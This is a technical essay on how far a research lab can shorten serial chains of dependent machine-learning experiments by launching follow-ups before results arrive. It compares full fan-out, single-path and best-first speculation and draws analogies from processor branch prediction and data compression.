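# Running experiments before earlier results are known: the compute cost of looking several research steps ahead

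## Experiments that must wait for earlier results

In experimental research, the result of one test often decides which test is worth running next. In machine learning, for example, a team trains a model with some change, measures it, and uses the measurement to pick the next change. If the team waits for each result before starting the next run, the project takes at least as long as all its runs combined, even if other computers are idle. A lab with spare computers can avoid some of the waiting by starting several possible next experiments before the current one finishes, then keeping only the one that the result calls for.

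Waiting for earlier results matters more now that AI systems do much of the work of AI research. They already write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies. The researchers list slow steps among the things that could hold back a sudden acceleration, above all training runs, which can last three months or more. They say there is no direct evidence yet on how much these steps would limit it.

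Starting experiments before earlier results are known might reduce the time spent waiting for them, though views differ on whether it would. One view is that the possible follow-ups multiply so fast that no lab could cover more than a few steps. Another is that a lab that forecasts results well can skip most of the follow-ups and still get far ahead. A third is that the problem is smaller than it seems, because many experiments are worth running whatever the earlier ones show.

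### Why the next experiment can depend on the last

Suppose a team has a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's numerical weights after each batch of training data. Testing it on a full-size model would take a lot of compute, so the team starts with a one-day run on a small model. If the small model learns faster than it did with the old optimizer, the obvious next step is to repeat the test on a model ten times larger. If training becomes unstable, with the error jumping around instead of falling, the team should rerun the small model with a lower learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment. If the new optimizer makes no difference, the team probably looks for a bug or drops the idea.

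Suppose a small training run is unstable. The team lowers the learning rate, the second run works, and the larger test can start on the third day with the setting that worked. The team could have launched the larger test on the first morning, but it would have used the original learning rate and run into the same problem using much more compute.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who described testing at small scale before a large run as standard practice. They said this is one reason large runs lose little time to bugs. One of them also said that some methods fail on small models but work on large ones. Training on human ratings of a model's answers, for example, may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A small test that shows no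 improvement therefore doesn't settle whether the method would work on a larger model, and the team still has to decide what to run next.

Other experiments must wait because they need something the earlier run produces. For example, nobody can fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower task) before the model exists, and a lab can't guess its trained weights the way it can guess at a missing decision. Running ahead therefore helps when the later experiment lacks only the information needed to choose it, as in the optimizer example.

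In a *serial chain* of experiments, nobody can choose the next experiment until the previous result is known. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project is a very pure example. A coding agent edits a training script, trains for five minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU), checks the error on data held back from training, keeps the edit only if it helped, and repeats. The software vendor SkyPilot, which later experimented with the project, puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour. In Karpathy's first overnight run, the agent made each new edit on top of the ones it had already kept. It found roughly 20 improvements, which together cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11%.

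### More experiments per day, or fewer days per project

Extra compute can let a lab finish more experiments per day, and it can sometimes shorten a project. A lab can get the first benefit without the second, though people often conflate them. A lab that doubles its machines can run two serial chains of experiments side by side and finish twice as many experiments a day, but neither chain ends any sooner.

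Running more experiments at once shortens a project when they don't all depend on earlier results. SkyPilot gave the autoresearch agent 16 GPUs instead of one, and the agent reached the same best error in about 8 hours, compared with about 72 hours for a one-at-a-time baseline. The faster run used up to 1.8 times as much compute, with 128 GPU-hours available to it and 72 to the baseline. The exact speedup is uncertain because SkyPilot simulated the baseline and has a product to promote, but a ninefold gain would be impossible if every edit had to wait for the one before.

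*AgentRxiv* gives a messier case.

*AgentRxiv* (2025) compared a single automated lab, in which AI agents run experiments and write them up, with three such labs working in parallel. The single lab took 50.6 hours and cost $92.0 for a run of 40 papers. The three parallel labs took 57.3, 64.0 and 42.4 hours and cost $279.6 in total. They were slightly slower on average because they shared machines, and some of their work was redundant. As a group, however, they reached the accuracy milestones sooner, though the speedup was much less than threefold for three times the spending.

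Wall-clock time matters most when research improves the researchers themselves, as when better AI systems help to build their successors. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one cycle of this feedback the generation time, and argues that the most explosive growth requires it to shrink towards zero.

### Why faster thinking doesn't shorten the runs

When one experiment depends on another, someone has to read the first result, decide what it means and write the code for the next run. AI researchers could do all of this much faster than people, which would shorten a series of experiments that must run one after another.

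Suppose a project consists of 40 experiments, each of which takes a day to run and depends on the one before. If human researchers also need a day of thinking before each run, the project takes 80 days. AI researchers who think 30 times faster would need 48 minutes before each run, or 32 hours in total, so the project would take a little over 41 days, which is still more than half the original time. Thinking a thousand times faster would save only about one more day, because the experiments would still take 40 days to run. Adding researchers would not shorten the project unless they found a way to run some of the experiments at the same time.

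The thirtyfold figure comes from the Forethought interviews. The interviewers asked five researchers to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, which multiplies the company's thinking by 900. The researchers guessed that AI progress would go between 2 and 20 times faster, with a lot of uncertainty, and most named the runtime of experiments as the main constraint. This is weak evidence for a number, because the interviewers questioned only five people, all from their own networks, in March 2024. The answers also mix two problems. One researcher pointed to a backlog of jobs waiting for machines, which more compute would clear. More compute would not shorten a serial chain in which each job already starts as soon as the previous one finishes.

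In *ASAP*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the gaps directly in a narrower kind of research, hyperparameter optimization, which is the search for good training settings. In each round of their system, several software tools propose settings, a language model picks one, and a training run tests it. To avoid waiting for planning between runs, the system forecasts the current run's result and plans the next run while the current one is still going. If the forecast is too far off, it plans again with the real result. Either way, the next run starts only after the current one ends, so the total time cannot be less than the sum of the training times.

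On tasks where a run took between about 9 seconds and 4 minutes, hiding the planning time saved about 10% of the total time on average and 25.6% in the best case. On deep-learning tasks, where runs took from 2 minutes to 48 hours, it saved only a few percent because planning was already a tiny share of the total. The longer the runs, the less time faster planning can save. *MLE-World* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of machine-learning programs without running them, also identifies execution time as the limit on how many ideas an AI agent can test.

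### Trammell's argument about serial depth

The general form of this limit comes from *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a July 2026 Epoch AI article by Phil Trammell, who heads the organisation's economics team.

He first points out that a manufacturer who doubles every input can at least double its output, but a lab that doubles its researchers gains almost nothing if they repeat the same work, because a second copy of a discovery is worthless. More research effort therefore speeds up progress only as far as people can split the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

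Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. They have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. Productivity won't double in ten minutes however many engineers join, because "no headcount can eliminate the time needed for these sequential steps". Trammell limits this claim to engineers who lack a technology for dividing up the work, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, which would let them test in parallel.

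He names two bottlenecks for AI. Researchers have to coordinate to avoid duplicating each other's work, and experiments have what he calls *serial depth*, meaning that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More compute lets a lab run more streams of experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each stream.

Some waiting happens within a training run, because each step adjusts the weights produced by the previous step. Other waiting happens between runs, when an experiment depends on an earlier result. Starting experiments early can reduce only the waiting between runs, since a run that takes a day still takes a day whenever it starts.

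Trammell also rules out running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best, because there are too many possible models. Even if each weight were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, and storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. This is correct but has little bearing on a real project, because a lab that wants to get ahead has to cover only the follow-ups its researchers would seriously consider. The optimizer team above, for example, had about three sensible next runs.

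Trammell allows that better tools could raise the ceiling, and he calls its height an important empirical question that researchers have barely studied. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. His simulator condition is also directly relevant to running experiments before earlier results are known, because someone who could forecast those results reliably would have part of what the simulator provides.

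### Starting the next experiment early

Processor designers long ago faced the same kind of waiting and dealt with it by guessing. Programs are full of branches, points where the next instruction depends on a comparison, such as whether an account balance is below zero. A modern processor guesses which way the branch will go and starts running that code before the comparison finishes. A correct guess saves time, but after a wrong one the processor discards the work and takes the other path. Computer scientists call this speculative execution. In research, the same tactic means launching a follow-up experiment based on a guess about a result that hasn't arrived. A wrong guess then wastes far more computing time, such as a day on a GPU cluster rather than a few billionths of a second on one chip.

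A *speculative run* is an experiment that a lab starts before it knows whether it will need the result. A *round* is the wall-clock time that one experiment takes, and many experiments can run in parallel during it. The *research tree* is a diagram of the possible experiments, which branches where different results would lead to different next experiments. The *branching factor*, written b, is the number of different next steps that an experiment's results could lead to. Improvements of 2% and 3% count as one branch if both would lead the team to try the larger model. For the optimizer, b was 3 (go larger, lower the learning rate, or look for a bug and perhaps stop).

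If planning the 40-experiment project takes no time, each experiment lasts exactly one day, and each depends on the result before it, then running the experiments one at a time takes 40 rounds, or 40 days, and uses 40 days of single-experiment compute. In real projects, runs differ in length and some experiments don't depend on earlier results. Those experiments can run in parallel, so this project is harder to speed up than a real one.

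If the lab looks one step ahead, it runs experiment 1 and the possible versions of experiment 2 on the first day. That evening, the result of experiment 1 shows which version of experiment 2 was the right one. If the lab ran that version, it already has the answer and can start experiment 3 on the second day. If this works every time, the lab completes two steps of the chain each day and the project takes 20 days. Completing four steps a day would take 10 days, and completing d steps a day would take 40/d days.

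If the lab ran the wrong versions of experiment 2, it throws them away and runs the right one the next day, when it would have run it anyway. So with machines to spare, a bad guess wastes compute but no time. The difficulty is the compute, because the number of possible experiments multiplies by b with every further step the lab tries to cover.

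## The case that covering every outcome costs too much

If each result in the 40-experiment project points to one of two next experiments, b is 2. On the first morning, the lab knows what experiment 1 is. Experiment 2 has two possible versions, one for each result of experiment 1. Each of those also has two possible results, so experiment 3 has four possible versions and experiment 4 has eight. If the lab starts every version on the first morning, it can't guess wrong. In the evening, it follows the real results down the research tree as far as the runs go. Starting the follow-ups to every possible result is called *full fan-out*. Processor designers call it eager execution.

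Completing two steps in a day this way takes 1 + 2 = 3 runs, and three steps take 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. If each experiment has b possible outcomes, covering d steps takes 1 + b + b^2 + ... + b^(d-1) = (b^d - 1)/(b - 1) runs. With two outcomes, ten steps take 1,023 runs and twenty take over a million.

The lab uses only ten of those 1,023 runs, one for each step, and throws away the other 1,013. The tenth step alone takes 512 runs. If both results of every experiment are equally likely, each of those 512 runs has a 1 in 512 chance of being the one the lab needs.

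A third outcome, as in the optimizer example, makes the count much larger. If every experiment had three possible successors, two steps would take 4 runs, three steps would take 13, and ten steps would take 29,524.

For the 40-experiment project, with every run lasting a day, the costs work out as follows.

| Steps completed per day | Days for the project | Runs per day, two outcomes | Runs per day, three outcomes | Total compute compared with one run at a time, two outcomes |
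|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 times |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 40 | 3.75 times |
| 5 | 8 | 31 | 121 | 6.2 times |
| 10 | 4 | 1,023 | 29,524 | about 100 times |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,575 | about 1.7 billion | about 52,000 times |

With three machines, looking one step ahead halves the project's time to 20 days and raises the number of runs from 40 to 60. A lab in a hurry would probably accept 50% more compute for that. But finishing in 4 days takes 4,092 runs, about 100 times the original compute. The argument against full fan-out applies to speedups of ten times or more, so someone who makes it can still accept that a lab should sometimes work one or two steps ahead.

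### Each doubling of compute adds one step

The formula also gives the number of steps that a fixed number of runs can cover. With two outcomes, P simultaneous runs cover log2(P + 1) steps, where log2 of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to give that number. Seven runs cover three steps because 7 + 1 = 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. Each doubling of compute therefore adds about one step per round. With three outcomes, adding a step takes about three times the compute.

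One more step is worth less the further ahead the lab already looks. Going from one step a day to two doubles the speed of the project, but going from ten to eleven makes it only 10% faster. In the 40-experiment project, the eleventh step would not save a day, because 40 experiments at eleven a day still take four days. The lab has to cover 14 steps a day to finish in three days, which takes 16,383 machines, 16 times as many as it needed to finish in four.

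Halving a project's time means covering twice as many steps per round, which roughly squares the number of machines needed. Five steps take 31 machines, ten take 1,023 and twenty take over a million. This matters for Ord's point that the most explosive growth needs the time for one research cycle to shrink towards zero. A lab whose compute doubled every year would complete one more step per round each year, so the speed of its serial chains would grow only linearly. The speedup stops once the lab covers the whole chain, since the project still takes one full round.

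SkyPilot's ninefold speedup on 16 GPUs is consistent with this argument. The autoresearch agent either keeps an edit or drops it, so two outcomes is a reasonable guess for b. Covering every outcome on 16 GPUs would then have sped up a strictly serial chain of edits only about fourfold. The rest of the gain most likely came from edits that could run in parallel.

### Seven runs that do the work of three

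Finding the highest learning rate at which training stays stable is a search with exactly this structure. Suppose a team knows that 0.001 is stable, that 0.009 is unstable, and that a single threshold separates the stable rates from the unstable ones above it. Testing one rate a day, the team starts in the middle with 0.005, which is stable. It then tries 0.007 and 0.006, which are both unstable. After three days the team knows that the threshold lies between 0.005 and 0.006, an eighth of the original range.

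With seven machines, the team can test 0.002, 0.003 and so on through 0.008 on the first day. The first four rates are stable and the last three are not, so the threshold lies between 0.005 and 0.006. The team gets the same answer in one day, but uses seven runs where three would have been enough one after another. Seven sequential runs would have halved the range seven times, to 1/128 of its original width. Getting that precision in a single day would take 127 runs.

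The seven rates are also every rate the one-at-a-time search could test. The first test is always 0.005. The second is 0.003 or 0.007, depending on the first result, and the third is 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 or 0.008. Covering every outcome therefore takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 runs.

The team learns so little from the runs because their results overlap. Once it knows that 0.005 is stable, the tests of 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004 add nothing. Seven unrelated yes-or-no questions would have 128 possible outcomes, but the seven learning rates have only eight, because only the number of stable rates varies.

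Choosing the learning rates more cleverly would not guarantee a better result. Marc Snir proved this in *On Parallel Searching* (1985) for a computer looking up an item in a sorted list. With p processors, the computer can compare the item with p entries at once, which divides the list into p + 1 roughly equal parts, and then repeat this in the one part that can hold the item. For a list of about a million entries, one processor needs 20 steps, 7 processors need 7, and 1,023 processors need 2. In general, p processors speed up the search only by a factor of log2(p + 1), and Snir concluded that "searching does not admit an efficient parallel solution."

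Snir's lower bound covers every method that looks at no more than p entries per step. He took the proof from earlier work by Gal and Miranker on finding a point on a continuous range, which is the learning-rate problem. In the proof, an opponent always gives the answers that leave the longest part of the range open, rather than fixing the threshold in advance. Seven tests cut the range into eight parts, and the longest is at least an eighth of the whole. So wherever the team places its seven tests, it can't be sure of more than three halvings.

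This is a worst-case result, so average results could be better. A team that already suspected the threshold was near 0.0055 would cluster its tests around that value and usually learn more.

Snir also found that on computers where only one processor at a time can read a given memory cell, telling every processor which part to search next takes so long that it cancels nearly all the gain from searching in parallel. Labs mostly avoid this problem because they can send a result to a thousand machines in seconds, a negligible delay when each run takes a day.

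### Why processors don't run every path

Processor designers worked out how many resources full fan-out needs, because running both sides of every branch is an obvious way to avoid waiting. In *The Inhibition of Potential Parallelism by Conditional Jumps* (1972), Riseman and Foster tried the idea on seven programs written for the CDC-3600, a conventional computer of the time. They imagined a machine with unlimited memory, registers and arithmetic units that executed each instruction as early as possible. They then asked how much faster the programs would run as the machine went past more conditional jumps (an older name for branches) before knowing which way they went.

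A processor that waits at every branch gains little from extra hardware. In *Branch Effect Reduction Techniques*, Uht, Sindagi and Somanathan (1997) put the speedup at about 1.6 times, partly because a typical program has only three to nine instructions between branches. They wrote that if branches caused no delay, programs could run 25 to 158 times faster than they do one instruction at a time. The figure of 25 comes from Riseman and Foster's seven programs.

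Most of that gain requires looking many jumps ahead. For a tenfold speedup, Riseman and Foster's machine had to handle up to 16 unresolved jumps at once in a typical program. Each jump has two possible outcomes, so covering every combination would take 2^16, or 65,536, sets of hardware. Riseman and Foster stressed how impractical this would be.

Twenty years later, Lam and Wilson measured the same gap in *Limits of Control Flow on Parallelism* (1992), using newer programs that included a C compiler and a document formatter. They recorded the instructions each program executed and calculated how many could have run at the same time under different rules. Across seven non-numerical programs, a machine that waited for each branch averaged 2.14 instructions at a time, while a machine given every branch result in advance averaged 158.26. Without those results, a machine could match the second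 figure only by running every possible path. Lam and Wilson point out that the hardware for this grows exponentially with the number of unresolved branches, and they call it infeasible in practice.

Covering every outcome only a few branches ahead is also impractical. A processor with room for six stretches of code after a branch can cover both sides of the first branch and both sides of the two branches after that, but nothing further. Augustus Uht, a computer engineer at the University of Rhode Island who spent years on alternatives, concluded in *Disjoint Eager Execution* (2002) that the cost is "prohibitive even to get a small fraction of the peak performance."

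Commercial designers seem to have agreed. As far as Smotherman knew when he wrote *Eager Execution / Dual Path / Multiple Path* (2010), no commercial processor had ever executed more than one path of a branch. Several academic papers claim that IBM mainframes of the 1960s and 1970s ran both sides, but he checked IBM's manuals and engineers' articles and concluded that the claim is a misreading. The machines fetched instructions from both sides to have them ready, but executed only one.

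This history is good evidence of how fast the hardware needed to cover every outcome grows, but weaker evidence of how much hardware a research lab would be willing to use. Branches arrive every few instructions, so a fast processor has dozens of them unresolved, and the extra hardware has to fit on a chip. A lab might need to work only three or four results ahead, and it can rent more machines. However, an experiment can easily have more outcomes than a branch, which has only two.

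### What the count takes for granted

In this count, every run takes the same time and compute. Projects often go from small runs to large ones, and for those the count is too low. Suppose the optimizer team's test on a model ten times larger uses ten times as much compute as the small test, and the other two follow-ups each use the same amount as the small test. Covering one extra step then takes the compute of 1 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 13 small runs, not 4. If the team had waited and found the small run unstable, it would have used 2. Full fan-out loses the savings that testing at small scale is meant to bring.

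Counting one extra machine for each possible outcome overstates the number needed when a long run comes first. During a ten-day training run, one spare machine can run three possible one-day follow-ups in turn, so the lab needs one extra machine instead of three. However, running the follow-ups early saves only one day out of eleven.

The count also treats the length of a round as fixed, however many machines the lab owns. In practice, a lab with 1,023 machines could first try putting them all on the one run it is sure to need. A proportional speedup would waste no compute, but the run will finish less than 1,023 times sooner because parts of it depend on earlier parts, as Trammell's idea of serial depth implies. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that some problems, such as physical simulations, consist of dependent steps that can't be run efficiently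 in parallel. The paper is about computation, not research planning, but an experiment made of such steps has a minimum length that extra machines can't reduce. Full fan-out makes most sense for runs that are already near that minimum.

The two remaining assumptions matter more. The first is that the lab has no idea which result is coming, so it has to cover unlikely results as fully as likely ones. A lab with good forecasts could skip most of the tree. The second is that every result changes the next choice. An experiment that the team would run whatever the earlier results adds to the number of runs without multiplying it.

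### Results that nobody listed

So far the lab has known the possible results in advance and has lacked only the compute to cover them. In real research, some results are unexpected. For example, the new optimizer might appear to learn faster only because a bug let held-out data leak into the training data. The right next experiment might then be one that nobody on the team had thought of, so the lab could not have started it early.

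Suppose each step has probability u of producing an unlisted result that calls for an unplanned experiment, and the lab has unlimited compute, so it can cover every listed result to any depth. In each round, the lab always completes the first step. It completes the second only if the first result was on the list, which has probability 1 - u, and the third only if the first two results were both on the list, which has probability (1 - u)^2. The expected number of steps per round is therefore 1 + (1 - u) + (1 - u)^2 + ... = 1/u. If one result in five is unlisted, the lab completes at most five steps per round on average, however much compute it has.

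The 40-experiment project then takes 8.8 days on average, even with unlimited machines. It takes one day, plus another for each surprise among the first 39 results, since a surprise in the last result doesn't delay anything. On average, a fifth of those 39 results are surprises, which adds 7.8 days.

With a limited number of machines, surprises also make extra compute much less useful. If every result is on the list, going from 31 machines to 1,023 cuts the project from 8 days to 4. If one result in five is a surprise, the same increase cuts it from about 12 days to between 9 and 10, and increasing further to a million machines saves less than one more day.

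The team could list more possible outcomes at each step. Suppose listing three outcomes leaves a one-in-five chance of a surprise at each step, and listing six leaves a one-in-ten chance. The longer list raises the limit from five steps per round to ten. But covering ten steps takes about 12 million runs with six outcomes per step, compared with 29,524 with three, so compute would then limit how far ahead the team can look.

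Thinking faster doesn't raise the limit, because the experiment that follows a surprise still takes a full round of its own.

The one-in-five surprise rate is only an example, and the real rate surely varies widely between kinds of work. In the learning-rate search it is close to zero, because each run is either stable or unstable and the team knows what to do in both cases. Early work on an unfamiliar method could easily have a surprise at every second step, which would limit the lab to two steps per round. For a lab with 1,023 machines and two listed outcomes per step, surprises are a tighter limit than the number of machines once they happen more than about one time in ten.

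Better forecasts of the listed results would not raise this limit, because the calculation already assumes the lab has all the compute it could want. The limit could rise if a forecaster thought of results the team had missed, or if the team planned a next experiment that would be worth running even after a surprise.

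## The case that forecasting outcomes makes speculation affordable

Full fan-out uses as much compute on the follow-up to an unlikely result as on the follow-up to a likely one, but a research team usually has some idea which result to expect. If the last nine optimizers all trained stably on the small model, the optimizer team has little reason to use a machine for the rerun with a lower learning rate. It could start only the follow-up to the result it expects, then the follow-up to the result it expects from that run, and so on. Each further step then adds one run, whereas full fan-out with two outcomes would roughly double the total number of runs.

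*Single-path speculation* means starting only the follow-ups to the forecast result at each step. Commercial processors have worked this way for decades, using branch prediction to make the forecasts.

### How a processor guesses a branch

The simplest method always makes the same guess, for example that the program will jump to another part of its code. According to *Branch Effect Reduction Techniques*, this is right only 40 to 60% of the time. Storing one bit per branch to record what it did last time, and guessing that it will do the same again, raises accuracy to 77 to 79%.

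A one-bit record causes an avoidable mistake in loops. Suppose a loop runs ten times whenever the program reaches it. The branch at the bottom jumps back to the top nine times and then lets the program move on. The one-bit predictor gets the tenth pass wrong. Its stored bit now records that the branch left the loop, so it also gets the first pass wrong the next time the loop runs.

A two-bit counter avoids the second mistake. It holds a number from 0 to 3, which goes up by one each time the program jumps and down by one each time it doesn't, stopping at 0 and 3. The processor guesses a jump if the number is 2 or 3. In the loop, the counter is at 3 and the tenth pass lowers it to 2, so the processor still guesses a jump the next time. The predictor is wrong once in ten passes instead of twice.

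Two-bit counters do badly on a branch that alternates between jumping and not jumping, and in the worst case they are wrong every time. History-based predictors fix this by storing the last several outcomes as a pattern and keeping a separate counter for each pattern. On an alternating branch, the counter for "jump, no jump, jump, no jump" soon predicts a jump. Some designs keep a history for each branch, while others keep one history for all branches, which is useful when the result of one comparison helps predict the next.

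*Speculative Execution and Instruction-Level Parallelism* (Wall, 1994) reported that two-bit counters level off at 92 or 93% accuracy no matter how many the processor has, while very large history-based predictors reach around 98%. The larger predictors cut wrong guesses from about 8 in 100 to 2 in 100, so the processor gets about four times as far between mistakes.

Processors get most of this accuracy from repetition. A program may execute the same branch millions of times, so the branch's past outcomes are a good guide to its next one. Accuracy still depends a lot on the program. Ahuja, Skadron and colleagues (1998), in *Multipath Execution*, measured one sophisticated predictor on five programs and found it was right 93% of the time on a Perl interpreter, but only 75% on a program that plays Go. A research team rarely faces exactly the same decision twice, so these percentages don't show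 how well anyone can forecast experiments.

### Eight levels of fan-out against a small predictor

Wall also directly compared prediction with full fan-out. He recorded the instructions that twelve SPEC92 benchmark programs executed, then simulated how many could have run at the same time, up to 64 per clock cycle. He repeated this for four hypothetical machines that differed in how well they handled obstacles other than branches.

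When the machines had no predictor, covering both sides of a single branch raised parallelism by about 30% on the two weaker machines and 50% on the two stronger ones. Covering both sides of up to eight branches in a row helped more, but only about as much as using a half-kilobit predictor (a table of 256 two-bit counters) without covering both sides of any branch.

Eight branches in a row have 256 possible combinations of outcomes, while the machine with the predictor followed one path. The test conditions favoured fan-out because Wall's simulator included only the instructions that the programs executed, so instructions on the wrong paths took up no room on the machine. On real hardware, they would have competed with the useful ones.

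Better prediction helped less than the gain in accuracy would suggest. On the strongest machine, replacing a one-kilobit predictor with a one-megabit predictor raised parallelism by 25% on average. On the two weaker machines, the increase was about 2%, because the programs were mostly waiting for other things, such as a free register or a value from memory. Wall concluded that a very large predictor is worthwhile only if the designers "get everything else right". The same is probably true in a lab, where even a perfect forecast of a result doesn't supply the trained model that the next experiment needs.

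### How far one chain of forecasts gets

For a lab, a forecast is good if it leads to the same next experiment as the real result would, even if it gets the exact number wrong. *Decision accuracy*, written p, is how often forecasts meet this standard.

Suppose the lab starts a chain of d runs on the first morning. It certainly needs the first. It needs the second only if its forecast of the first result was right, which has probability p, and the third only if its first two forecasts were both right, which has probability p^2. The chance that the lab will need a given run, found by multiplying the chances of all the results that lead to it, is the run's *cumulative probability*. Adding these up gives the average number of steps that the lab completes in one round:

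1 + p + p^2 + ... + p^(d-1) = (1 - p^d)/(1 - p)

At a forecast accuracy of p = 0.9, ten runs complete 6.5 steps on average. Running every branch, with two possible outcomes per step, would take between 63 and 127 runs to get that far. The formula doesn't include the number of possible outcomes, so steps with six outcomes need no more runs than steps with two, provided the forecasts are equally accurate.

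The average number of steps can't exceed 1/(1 - p), where p is the forecast accuracy, however long the chain. This ceiling is 2 steps at p = 0.5, 5 at 0.8, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Improving accuracy therefore raises the ceiling more when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 60% adds half a step, while going from 90% to 95% adds ten.

Unlisted results always count as wrong forecasts, so they limit how high p can be. If one result in five is unlisted, p is at most 0.8, which gives the same limit of five steps per round as before.

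The formula also assumes that the lab forecasts the tenth result as accurately as the first. That is doubtful, because the lab must forecast the tenth before it has learned anything from the previous nine. If accuracy is 90% for the first result and drops by five percentage points with each further step, the ceiling falls from 10 steps to about 4.5. The lab can make new forecasts every evening, once the real results are in, but by then it has already used the compute for the day's runs.

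### Giving each run to the likeliest experiment

Single-path speculation stops being a good use of machines once the later runs in the chain are unlikely to be needed. If each prediction has an 80% chance of being right, the twentieth run has about a 1.4% chance of being needed, while the run for the other result of the first experiment, which the lab skipped, has a 20% chance.

*Best-first speculation* means giving each free slot to the run the lab is most likely to need, wherever it is in the research tree. Uht developed this compromise between single-path speculation and full fan-out for processors and called it disjoint eager execution.

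In a 1995 talk, Uht and Vijay Sindagi worked through the rule for p = 0.7. The best speculative run follows the forecast result and has a probability of 0.7. The next two continue the same chain, at 0.49 and 0.34. The fourth run is the follow-up to the unexpected first result, at 0.3, because the next run on the chain has a probability of only 0.24. That run comes fifth, and a run on a side branch comes sixth, at 0.21.

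Best-first speculation completes 3.28 steps on average with seven runs, including the first experiment, which the lab certainly needs. A single chain of seven runs completes 3.06 steps on average, and full fan-out completes exactly 3.

Those averages are sums of cumulative probabilities. Each step of the real project uses exactly one run, so each run adds the probability that it is the one used. The lab gets the highest total by picking the runs with the highest probabilities. It never has to pick a follow-up without the experiment before it, because a follow-up can't be more likely than the experiment that leads to it.

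Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, proved that this rule is the best possible for a similar problem in text generation, where a fast program drafts several possible continuations and a large language model checks them all at once. Their proof allows some steps to be more predictable than others, so it carries over to research trees in which some results are much easier to forecast. But it requires every run to take one slot and the same amount of time.

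Best-first speculation has a small advantage over single-path speculation and full fan-out with few machines, and the advantage grows with more. With 31 machines and forecasts that are right with probability p = 0.8, single-path speculation and full fan-out both complete about five steps per round, while best-first speculation completes 6.6.

### When side branches start to pay

The most likely side branch is always the follow-up to an unexpected result in the first experiment, which has probability 1 - p. A run k steps beyond the first experiment on the main chain has probability p^k. The lab should therefore extend the main chain until p^k falls below 1 - p, and only then start a side branch.

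Suppose each experiment has two possible outcomes and a lab forecasts the right one with probability p. An experiment n steps ahead on the predicted chain will be needed with probability p^n. Once that falls below 1 − p, the next machine is better used on the alternative to the first forecast. At p = 0.7 this happens four steps ahead, as in Uht and Sindagi's example. It happens eight steps ahead at 0.8, 22 at 0.9, and 459 at 0.99. A lab with 20 machines and 90% accuracy should therefore put all of them on one chain.

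Uht argued that extending a single path wastes more hardware than following side branches, even when a processor predicts more than 90% of branches correctly. This is true of the machines he had in mind, which look past dozens of branches at once, but not of a small lab. Even for his machines, the gain at high accuracy is modest. For p = 0.9, Uht and Sindagi drew a tree with 24 paths on the main line and ten on side branches. A lab using the same tree, plus the first experiment, would complete 10.1 steps on average with 35 runs, compared with 9.7 for a single chain of 35.

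In Uht and Sindagi's simulations, their processor ran five programs 26 to 31 times faster than one that executes instructions strictly in sequence. Their design combined best-first speculation with a second technique, which runs code early when a branch has no effect on it. Uht later wrote that best-first speculation alone doesn't bring the big gains, so the result doesn't show how much forecasts help by themselves.

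### A limit from data compression

Best-first speculation makes the best use of a given number of runs, but it still has a limit. The limit comes from a data compression method that Brian Tunstall developed in a doctoral thesis in the late 1960s. The method cuts a stream of symbols into pieces of different lengths and gives every piece a code of the same length. If 90% of the symbols are zeros, a long string of zeros can become a single piece, which saves space.

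To choose the pieces, the method starts with the shortest ones and repeatedly splits the most probable piece into longer ones. *Efficient Implementation of the Generalized Tunstall Code Generation Algorithm* (2008) explains that splitting a piece raises the average length by that piece's probability, so the most probable piece is always the best to split. Best-first speculation follows the same rule, choosing the most probable run instead of the most probable piece to split. *Speculative Decoding via Exponential Races* (Kobus and Gündüz, 2025) identifies this match for text generation and uses it to work out how much text a model can produce per round.

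The limit depends on how uncertain each result is. Information theory measures this with *entropy*, in bits. For an experiment that leads to one of two next experiments, with probabilities p and 1 - p, the entropy is

H(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 - p) × log2(1/(1 - p))

A result that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit. If the forecast is right 90% of the time, the lab gets 0.15 bits of information from a result that confirms it and 3.3 bits from one that contradicts it. The average is 0.47 bits, and it falls to 0.08 bits at 99% accuracy.

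Suppose a lab starts N runs in a round, and each result leads to one of two next experiments. With one run, the real results can lead to two places in the tree. Each further run replaces one of those places with two new ones, so the round can end in N + 1 places.

Finding out which of N + 1 places is the right one gives the lab at most log2(N + 1) bits, and it gives that much only if all the places are equally likely. But the lab found its place by following a series of results, each of which gave H(p) bits on average. The average number of steps multiplied by H(p) therefore can't exceed log2(N + 1), which means that

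average steps per round ≤ log2(N + 1)/H(p)

At p = 0.5 the entropy is 1 bit, and the formula gives the same count as full fan-out. For the seven runs at p = 0.7, the limit is 3.40 steps, and best-first speculation reaches 3.28.

The formula of Kobus and Gündüz for text generation reduces to this one when there are two possible continuations at each point. They don't apply it to research, so the figures for experiments below are a new calculation. The figures assume 1,000 runs per round, equal accuracy at every step and no surprises.

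| Decision accuracy | Steps per round, single path | Steps per round, best-first | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 11.2 | 11.3 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 103.4 | 123.4 |

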